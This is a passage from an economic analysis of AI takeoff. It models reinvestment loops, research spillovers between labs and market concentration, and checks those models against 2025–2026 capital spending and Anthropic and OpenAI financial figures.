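Y_i is the firm's revenue and Y_total is both firms' combined revenue. θ measures increasing returns, or how strongly growth speeds up with size. Here σ measures spillovers (not substitution, as it did earlier). At σ = 0 a firm benefits only from its own size, and at σ = 1 it benefits only from the size of the whole field.

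Suppose θ is 1, k is 0.1 a year, and the firms start with revenues of 0.6 and 0.4, the same split as Davidson's two countries.

| Spillover σ | Larger firm's share after total revenue grows tenfold | After it grows 1,000-fold | Total becomes infinite after | Extra investment the smaller firm needs to keep its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 99.9% | 16.7 years | 50% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 99% | 13.5 years | 22% |
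| 0.9 | 62% | 69% | 10.7 years | 4% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 10 years | none |

With complete spillovers, total growth runs away while the firms' shares stay fixed. If spillovers are even slightly incomplete, the larger firm pulls ahead, and its share would approach 100 percent if growth never stopped. But at σ = 0.9 this happens so slowly that total revenue would have to grow about 36-million-fold before the larger firm had 90 percent of it. Growth would almost certainly hit a physical or economic limit first. So sharing most improvements might protect competition nearly as well as sharing all of them, but sharing half would not.

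The last column matters for outside finance because, when few improvements leak out, the smaller firm has to invest 50 percent more than its rival, relative to its size, to keep up. When most leak out, a modest amount of extra funding is enough.

Complete spillovers keep shares fixed only if the firms invest at the same rate. Suppose σ is 1 and the smaller firm's k is half the larger one's. By the time the larger firm has grown 100-fold, the smaller one has grown only tenfold. A firm can therefore copy everything its rival discovers and still fall behind because it buys too few chips.

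### Improvements that circulate between firms

The table also shows that total growth runs away sooner when firms share more. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives the stronger result that sharing can make a field amplify its own progress even when no single lab could do so alone. For one lab, he divides the boost that a small improvement gives to later research by how much harder the next improvement becomes. If this ratio is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. For several labs, a matrix like the one for chips and software replaces the ratio, and the field amplifies its own improvements if the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds 1.

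Suppose each of two labs has a ratio of 0.6 on its own and gains another 0.5 from the other lab's improvements. Neither could sustain acceleration alone. But if both improve by 1 percent, each later improves by a further 1.1 percent, and then by 1.21 percent. This requires benefits to flow in both directions. If the second lab copies the first and gives nothing useful back, the copying helps it catch up but doesn't speed up the field, because the eigenvalue stays at 0.6 however much it copies.

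Burtsev simulates three ways of organising AI research. The table gives the time until the first participant reaches AGI, and the time from then until one reaches ASI (artificial superintelligence, which he models as a higher threshold on the same scale).

| Organisation | Research effort | Delay before an improvement helps research | Years to AGI | Further years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed labs | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
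| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The closed labs share little, and their capabilities diverge as each builds mainly on its own work. The open ecosystem has less research effort, a longer delay and weaker labs than the closed case, so its faster progress must come from sharing. The size of this speed advantage depends entirely on how strong Burtsev makes the links between labs, and he describes all these parameters as illustrative.

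In Burtsev's model, a bigger research budget speeds up progress but doesn't raise the ratio above 1. Cunningham and colleagues get a different answer because their budget grows when AI improves, while Burtsev sets research effort independently of AI improvement. His result is therefore about shared discoveries, and reinvested revenue would add more feedback.

### Conditions for one firm to take the market

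Korinek and Vipra describe two ways in which the market for large AI models might tip towards one firm. In the first, the cost of building a leading model grows faster than the market. Suppose such a model costs $1 billion and AI firms together earn $5 billion above their running costs, which is enough to support five firms. If the cost triples while earnings double, the market can support only three.

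Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for leading AI systems roughly tripled each year over about 15 years. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI company revenue has also about tripled each year, with some exceptions. At those rates, the number of firms that could cover their costs would stay about the same, though the figures are for different periods. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

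The second way is for a lab's best internal models to help it build the next generation sooner. If research doesn't get harder too quickly, the leading lab moves further and further ahead. This is the two-firm example with θ above zero and σ below 1.

Data from users might have a similar effect, since a better model attracts more users, whose feedback improves it further. In Zhang and Zhang's model, equality between competitors becomes unstable once firms learn from data fast enough relative to how quickly the data loses value. One firm then takes the market, even without predatory pricing or barriers to entry. Their simulations support this result but use the same mechanisms as their equations, so they are better evidence that the mathematics works than that AI markets behave this way.

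User data may also not be so decisive. Korinek and Vipra point out that it isn't the main source of improvement in AI models. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that feedback data can favour the firm that is behind if each extra piece of data adds much less than the one before.

The market's early history doesn't look like tipping toward one firm either. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had a large technical lead. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. In head-to-head comparisons judged by users, OpenAI's best model had about a 55 percent chance of beating Google's and a 58 percent chance of beating the fourth-ranked lab's.

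This is good evidence that rivals could copy or rediscover what the leader had done. It is weaker evidence about labs whose own AI does much of the research, because AI's effect on research was still small in 2024.

### How much a compute advantage is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that divide their compute between customers, capability research and safety research. Every lab's compute doubles every six months regardless of its revenue, so the race has no reinvestment loop. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it.

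In Gan's calibration, a lab needs four times as much research compute to double its pace. The best-equipped lab takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. By the same formula, a lab with half of the best-equipped lab's research compute takes 22 months, one with a quarter takes 27, and one with a tenth takes 33.

A large advantage in compute produces a lead of surprisingly few months. The gap in capability can still be wide for a while, because progress is fastest near the end. When the best-equipped lab finishes, the lab with half its compute has covered only about 44 percent of the distance, and it covers the rest in the next four months. Whether the leader captures the gains depends on what it can do in those four months, such as signing long contracts or buying up chips. Gan's model ends at the finish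 line, so it doesn't include what the leader does with its lead.

Gan also finds that sharing changes how hard labs race. If every lab immediately published its findings about capabilities, no lab could get ahead by doing more research. Each lab would also bear all the extra danger from its research, since its discoveries would make everyone's AI more powerful. In the model, the labs then slow to the pace they would choose together, and the 18 months stretch to 69.

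This complicates the two-firm example, which assumed that firms invest just as much when rivals get all the benefit. With complete sharing, k might fall, so shared growth could be slower. Gan's numbers deserve little weight because they come partly from assumptions and partly from a scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. But the incentive is plausible even if the danger is much smaller. In practice, releases also arrive late and leave things out, so firms still have some reason to race.

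### The case for shared growth

An optimist about competition can argue that a leading firm loses some of its advantage at every stage of reinvestment. Its discoveries reach rivals, its customers keep much of the value, and investors give its competitors money to buy the same chips.

Copying can replace much of the compute a follower needs to keep pace. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a country six months behind the leader in AI. Without copying, it needs half the leader's compute to keep pace. In the main calibration, where it can copy, its own research needs only 1.7 percent of the leader's compute, and copying supplies roughly four-fifths of its progress. Such a follower can stay close without ever matching the leader's spending, but it can't overtake by copying, and the last part of the gap is the slowest to close.

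Firms probably copy each other more easily than countries do. Engineers change employers, and a competitor can train its model on the answers of the leader's model (distillation). If leading firms also benefit from what others discover, Burtsev's result suggests that growth could be faster and more widely shared.

Competition also passes gains on to customers. Korinek and Vipra report that in 2024 the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running their models, while Meta gave its Llama models away. In less than 20 months, OpenAI cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent. If its prices fell by as much, OpenAI would have had to sell 12.5 times as much output to keep its revenue the same.

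Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which people said how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots. The value to users was well above what the companies earned. If a firm always captures the same small fraction of this value, its reinvestment loop is slower but no weaker in percentage terms. The loop weakens if the fraction falls as AI improves. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) describes some ways this could happen: better tools, and software that sends easy questions to cheaper models, can please customers while reducing what they spend. Openly available models could push prices down further.

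In Zhang and Zhang's model, lower AI prices raise the industry's total revenue. Cheaper AI leads customers to build systems that reason for longer and use more tools, so their use of compute grows by more than the price falls. Reinvestment across the industry could therefore stay strong even as competition kept any one firm from controlling it.

The optimist's final argument is that a lab with few customers can use outside investment to buy as much compute as the market leader, at least for a while. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI labs pay for most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue. In the constant-returns example, the slower firm needs outside money worth 30 percent of its revenue to grow as fast as its rival. Outside money also lets a firm spend more than its revenue on compute, and a firm that spends twice its revenue would grow at 80 percent a year.

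If all this holds, the whole industry's growth could run away while several firms stayed close together and their customers kept much of the gain. The argument is persuasive about the recent past, but much of it depends on choices that firms could reverse. Korinek and Vipra note that labs published their research much more freely before ChatGPT. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* similarly suggests that firms releasing openly available models may stop once they have nearly caught up. A leader could also keep its best systems to itself, as in Kokotajlo's plan.

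### When outside money favours the leader

Outside investment doesn't have to help the firms that are behind. Its effect depends on how steeply funding rises with a firm's size, which one parameter, ω (omega), can represent in the two-firm example:

firm i's share of the outside money = K_i^ω / (K_1^ω + K_2^ω)

K_1 and K_2 are the two firms' capital stocks, which again start at 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose investors provide new money worth 20 percent of the combined capital in a year. The table shows how much this initially adds to each firm's growth.

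| ω | How investors divide the money | Larger firm | Smaller firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | equally | 17 points | 25 points |
| 1 | in proportion to size | 20 points | 20 points |
| 2 | in proportion to the square of size | 23 points | 15 points |

Outside money narrows the lead if ω is below 1 and widens it if ω is above 1. Nobody seems to have estimated ω for AI firms. The evidence is mostly individual deals, some suggesting that ω is below 1 and others that it is above 1.

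xAI's rapid rise suggests a low value. So does competition between cloud companies, since each wants a leading AI lab among its customers. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how this works. A cloud company buys shares in an AI lab, and the lab spends much of the money on that company's computers. If the cloud company earned a margin of 40 percent on those sales, a dollar invested and spent this way would really cost it 60 cents. Such an investor can afford to support a lab that a purely financial investor would refuse. The same arrangement favours labs that already have a cloud partner over those that don't.

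A high valuation lets the leading firm raise money while giving up less of the company. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion, so it gave up about 4 percent of the company. A lab valued at $20 billion would have had to give up a third to raise the same amount. OpenAI also required investors in that round, including Nvidia, not to fund its rivals. If a leader can impose this condition on its investors, raising money may also reduce the funding available to its competitors.

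Korinek and Vipra compare AI with earlier digital platforms, where many entrants lost money for years because each hoped to become the monopolist. On this view, investors support trailing AI firms partly because they expect competition to end with one winner, which could be the firm they backed. Investors could stop funding the other firms as soon as one looked certain to win, even if the others' technology was only slightly worse.

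*Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans and Chatbots* (2026) presents a model in which the returns to an AI model's skill rise exponentially. For a wide range of assumptions, firms spend as much on training as their finances allow. Most of these investments fail to pay off, which could leave lenders with a crisis of bad AI debts. A firm with more money can both train a better model and survive the losses.

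Larger companies can then absorb a weakened competitor without formally buying it. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a lab it had funded, in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal.

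## How much revenue and output now goes into compute

How long investors keep paying for a firm's compute depends partly on how much of it the firm could pay for with revenue from customers. Outsiders long had to estimate this from leaks, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to publish its accounts when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI has not yet done so, and its recent figures come mostly from leaked investor presentations. The best available measure of worldwide spending on compute is the capital spending of the companies that build the data centres.

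### Capital spending as a share of world output

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta build much of the world's AI computing capacity, for themselves and for the AI labs that rent it. In the third quarter of 2026 they spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That was 84 percent of what they spent in all of 2024, which puts the 2024 total at about $250 billion. They expect to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026.

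Reuters adds Oracle to the four companies and counts $557 billion in spending for the first nine months of 2026, double the year-earlier figure, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that the same five companies spent $230 billion in their latest quarter, up from $106 billion a year earlier. The table assumes that spending in the fourth quarter of each year stays at the third-quarter level. It compares every total with the World Bank's figure for world output in 2025, which is $118 trillion according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

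| Year | Companies | Capital spending | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | four | $250 billion | 0.2% |
| 2025 | five | $380 billion | 0.3% |
| 2026 | five | $790 billion | 0.7% |

Some of this money goes to warehouses and ordinary servers, so the total overstates what these companies spend on AI. But the table also leaves out Chinese companies and SpaceX, which alone plans to invest $88 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The true figure is probably about 0.7 percent and is unlikely to exceed 1.5 percent.

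*GATE* predicts that 10 percent of world output will go into compute, about 50 times the share in March 2025, which implies a share of 0.2 percent at that time. The share has more than tripled since then and would have to rise another 15-fold to reach 10 percent. The next table shows how long that would take at different rates of spending growth, if world output grows at 3 percent a year. It converts the continuous growth rates in Davidson's 2023 model to annually compounded ones.

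| Growth in spending on compute | Rate per year | Years until it reaches 10% of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's cautious rate | 11% | 39 |
| Davidson's best guess | 25% | 14 |
| Davidson's aggressive rate | 49% | 7 |
| The five companies in 2026 | 100% | 4 |

Spending is growing much faster than Davidson assumed, and the faster growth began before AI had reached his wake-up point. By his figures, the market for AI chips was about $20 billion a year in 2022. If the wake-up point had come that year, growth at his best-guess rate would have brought the market to about $50 billion by 2026. Actual spending on AI chips is several times that, even if chips make up only half of what the five companies spend.

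The figures are a weaker test of GATE, because spending of 0.7 percent may only show that real investors have doubts, possibly justified, that the model's planner doesn't have. Neither comparison helps determine whether growth would run away, because the condition for runaway growth doesn't depend on the share of output that people invest.

### Cash flow as a limit

In the first nine months of 2025, the five companies put about 66 percent of the cash from their operations into capital spending. A year later the figure was 103 percent, and in the latest quarter it was 116 percent, which they can't sustain indefinitely. By PYMNTS's count, only Microsoft still covered its spending from operating cash.

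That cash grew by 29 percent over the year. If the companies could no longer raise the share they invest, spending growth would slow to about that rate, which is close to Davidson's best guess. They can delay this by borrowing. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that they and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. It also cites a Bank of America forecast that capital spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027. That would be about 1 percent of world output and would exceed cash flow by some $163 billion. But in the bank's November survey, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months.

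Very little of the cash comes from selling AI. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, roughly an eighth of what the four largest builders spent. The builders earn money from AI in other ways too, for example by selling it through their cloud services, but most of their income still comes from older businesses such as advertising and retail. At world scale, then, the present boom is better described as existing output paying for compute than as AI output paying for more AI. (The labs' compute bills can't simply be added to the builders' spending, because the labs mostly rent the same machines.)

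### Anthropic's compute bill

Dividing a firm's compute spending by its revenue gives an estimate of its reinvestment share. If the share is above 1, the firm spends more on compute than it takes in from customers and needs outside money to fund the gap. If it is below 1, the firm may still need outside money to cover staff and other costs.

The half-year figures in the next table come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Those for the third quarter of 2026 come from The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), and the compute bill a year earlier is calculated from the growth rates in that article. Both articles draw on Anthropic's stock market filing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the filing's interim accounts are unaudited, but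 they are much better evidence than a leak.

| Period | Compute | Revenue | Compute ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | $1.16 billion | 2.0 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $2.05 billion | $1.38 billion | 1.5 |
| First half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | $16.29 billion | 0.55 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | $16.96 billion | 0.58 |

Anthropic's compute bill nearly quintupled in a year, but its revenue grew twelvefold, so it went from spending two dollars on compute for each dollar of revenue to spending a little over half a dollar. The share of revenue spent on compute can therefore fall while compute spending grows very fast, as long as revenue grows faster.

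The ratio is only a rough stand-in for s in the one-equation model. Anthropic's compute bill is mostly rent, and it covers machines the company already had as well as new ones, so a firm whose compute never grew would still have a positive ratio.

The ratio was lowest in the second quarter of 2026, at 0.48. It then rose because Anthropic needed more machines than it had ordered. Of the $9.9 billion it spent on compute in the third quarter, $5 billion went to short-term contracts. Anthropic says these cost "significantly more" than multi-year ones, but the filing doesn't state how much more. GATE includes this kind of adjustment cost. The short-term contracts and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

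Anthropic's future bills are far larger. It has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $900 billion, nearly all for compute. About $71 billion falls due within 12 months of September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). Roughly half of the total falls due before the end of 2030, an average of a little over $100 billion a year.

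Anthropic's run rate, its latest sales scaled to a full year, was $81 billion at the end of October, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. If revenue stayed there, the commitments alone would bring the ratio to about 0.9 in the first year and to an average of 1.3 through 2030. To keep the ratio at 0.58, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $180 billion a year. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for the company's products is close to saturation, in which case Anthropic could struggle to pay for its commitments.

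At the end of September, Anthropic had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). In November, the share sale and a private placement raised another $107 billion, of which about $2 billion went to the founders. Together, these funds would cover slightly more than half of the commitments through 2030. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies that supply Anthropic or its data centres bought the $26 billion private placement, so part of the money Anthropic raised will return to them as payment for compute.

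### OpenAI's leaked figures

There is no comparable compute figure for OpenAI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) cites reports on an investor presentation that put the company's third-quarter revenue at about $10 billion and its operating loss at $10.9 billion. Total costs were therefore about $20.9 billion, or about $2.09 per dollar of revenue, which is an upper limit on compute spending per dollar of revenue.

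*OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the Financial Times gives a larger loss of $13.5 billion. Both figures could be right, because the smaller loss equals the 109 percent of revenue that OpenAI gave investors as its "adjusted" result, and companies usually leave pay in shares out of such results. Anthropic's adjusted costs were about $0.85 per dollar of revenue in the same quarter.

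If compute made up the same fraction of costs at OpenAI as at Anthropic, OpenAI's ratio would be 1.3 or 1.4, depending on which loss figure is used. This estimate is a guess, since OpenAI has many more free users, who use compute but pay nothing. OpenAI's ratio seems likely to be higher than Anthropic's, but it is less certain to be above 1.

OpenAI's forecasts assume that revenue from customers will gradually replace money from investors. In February 2026 it told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. By July the plan had grown to $856 billion, while forecast cash burn (the money the company spends beyond what it takes in) had fallen to $278 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says 856bn* (Stan, 2026). On those numbers, outside money would cover at most a third of the compute, and customers would have to pay for the rest and for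 the company's other costs.

The near-term part of that forecast has already slipped. OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to people who spoke to The Information for *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The 2026 figure is about 80 percent higher than an earlier forecast. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) adds that the company expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, which implies about $35 billion in 2026. The ratio of total spending to revenue would then fall from 2.3 to 1.4 in one year, but only if revenue triples.

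Run rates should be treated with particular caution. In October OpenAI put its run rate at about $50 billion, about $20 billion less than investors had heard a month earlier, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, or $40 billion annualized. With sales growing by half each quarter, that is consistent with a run rate of $50 billion but hard to reconcile with $70 billion.

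### How fast compute grows and what it does

Davidson and colleagues cite a seven-month doubling time for world AI compute, which means it grows about 3.3-fold a year. The five companies' spending has only doubled in a year. If a dollar also buys 28 percent more computation each year, as in Davidson's historical data, doubled spending yields about 2.6 times as much new compute. The remaining growth may come from companies moving money from ordinary data centres to AI chips, which they can't do forever. Or the stock of compute may now be growing more slowly than it did.

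Growth of 3.3 times a year is hard to reconcile with GATE's adjustment costs. GATE retires 30 percent of chips each year, so growth at that rate means adding 2.6 times existing capacity annually. At that pace, GATE's default formula makes each unit cost about 71 times its basic price, and even the mildest setting makes it cost 15 times as much. Chip makers charge high prices, but not nearly that high. The formula is probably too steep for years in which AI can still draw factory space, electricity and money from other uses. It could become more realistic once AI dominates the chip industry. The formula's steepness is one of the few model parameters on which recent data give fairly definite evidence, although GATE's ten-year results depend only mildly on it.

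The loop also depends on what the compute is used for. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most 27 percent of its compute budget on serving paying customers, down from 44 percent a year earlier. Free access took up to 7 percent. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66 percent, or $5.9 billion, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. If only these three uses count as investment, the reinvestment share was 0.36, down from 1.03 a year earlier.

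Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how much goes to experiments and how much to the final training of new models. Cunningham and colleagues write that one of the biggest unknowns in their model is how research spending is divided among people, data and the different uses of compute. This division determines the weight of each of the two money loops in their condition, so without it even perfect revenue figures would not be enough to calculate the strength of a firm's loop.

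### How revenue responds to better models

Based on the earlier calibration's tentative numbers, the money loops could make up for weak feedback in research if each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised a firm's revenue by 4 to 7 percent.

A crude estimate is well above this. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about 31-fold between the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so revenue grew about 24 percent per point, compounded.

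Part of that growth came from taking business from rivals, and combining the two leading firms' revenue removes some of this effect. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue nearly tripled in a year, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), which puts the year-earlier figure at about $3.4 billion. Suppose both firms' models improved at Anthropic's pace, gaining 12 points over the year.

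| Revenue, third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | Growth | Per index point |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.3 times | 23% |
| OpenAI | 2.9 times | 9% |
| Both together | 5.6 times | 15% |

The combined estimate is equivalent to revenue growing almost ninefold for every 15 points. This is still two to four times what the condition requires and, taken at face value, would mean the firms' loops already sustain their own acceleration.

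This estimate should not be taken at face value, because it counts all of the year's revenue growth as the result of better models. Anthropic also more than doubled its spending on serving customers between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. The company says that demand has consistently exceeded its compute, so some of the extra revenue came from having more compute to sell. If revenue rose in proportion to spending on serving, the growth left to attribute to better models would be about 16 percent per point for Anthropic instead of 23.

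The effect of adoption is harder to remove. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The models may have become much more useful to them, or the customers may still have been working out how to use models that were already good enough. In the second case, growth would continue for a time without any progress in AI and then stop, regardless of changes in the index.

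Lower prices, however, reduce the revenue available to spend on compute. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52 percent instead of 47. The effect is small so far, and the filing doesn't attribute it to rivals, but competition would weaken the reinvestment loop by pushing prices down.

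The same accounts can be used to estimate α in the one-equation model, but the estimates are of little use because they vary so much with the period chosen. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its compute bill, which gives an α of 1.6, well within the runaway range. From the second to the third quarter, the bill grew 78 percent and revenue 47 percent, which gives an α of about 0.7. The technology didn't change enough in one summer to explain the difference. Anthropic orders most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the bill in any single quarter reflects old forecasts and last-minute purchases as much as the returns to compute.

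Rising growth rates would be a more direct sign of runaway growth. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144 percent to 47 percent in the third quarter. Its run rate rose by about 14 percent in October, which would compound to 48 percent over a quarter, so growth seems to have steadied at the lower rate. OpenAI's growth sped up. The two companies' growth rates have no shared upward trend, but a few quarters of data from two companies are too little to establish whether growth is running away.

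### OpenAI and Anthropic change places

If being larger helps a firm grow and discoveries don't spread between firms, the larger of two firms should pull ahead. OpenAI had $2 billion of annual recurring revenue at the end of 2023, dozens of times the $41 million Anthropic earned that year, according to Mint.

| Quarter | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $3.4 billion | $1.4 billion | 29% |
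| Second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | 63% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion | 63% |

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue and then stopped gaining on it. The comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. But even after deducting all of Anthropic's partner fees and marketing, which together take about 19 percent of its revenue, Anthropic still has 58 percent of the two firms' total.

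This is evidence against strong increasing returns to a firm's size, at least so far, and against reading too much into reinvestment shares. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by its first filing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. It therefore overtook OpenAI after using only about $10 billion of investors' money, while OpenAI expects to burn more than four times that in 2026 alone. In the two-firm example, the difference would appear in k, the constant that measures how well a firm turns its size into growth. Much of the difference is probably due to a popular coding product, and no takeoff model has a parameter for that.

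Anthropic estimates in its filing that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. Mint thinks these probably include other AI labs that train their models on Claude's answers. That would be about $2 billion of sales in the first nine months, an unknown part of which helped competitors copy Anthropic. This suggests that the spillover parameter σ is above zero, but it doesn't show whether σ is 0.5 or 0.9, a difference that mattered a lot in the two-firm example.

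Compute shares are harder to track because Anthropic doesn't publish its capacity in gigawatts. OpenAI plans to spend nearly twice as much up to 2030 as the roughly $450 billion Anthropic has committed for the same period. But OpenAI could abandon its plan more easily than Anthropic could abandon its contracts, and Anthropic will probably sign more of them.

The companies that own the machines show little sign of diverging. Of the capital spending that the four largest planned for 2026, Amazon accounts for about 30 percent, Google 27, Microsoft 23 and Meta 19, and no share moved by more than two points between the January and October plans. SpaceX could change this, because it plans to invest $278 billion in 2027, more than any of the four expects to spend in 2026. Amazon and Google will together own 28 percent of Anthropic after the share sale, so even if Anthropic outgrew its rivals, a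 substantial part of the gain would go to two of its competitors.
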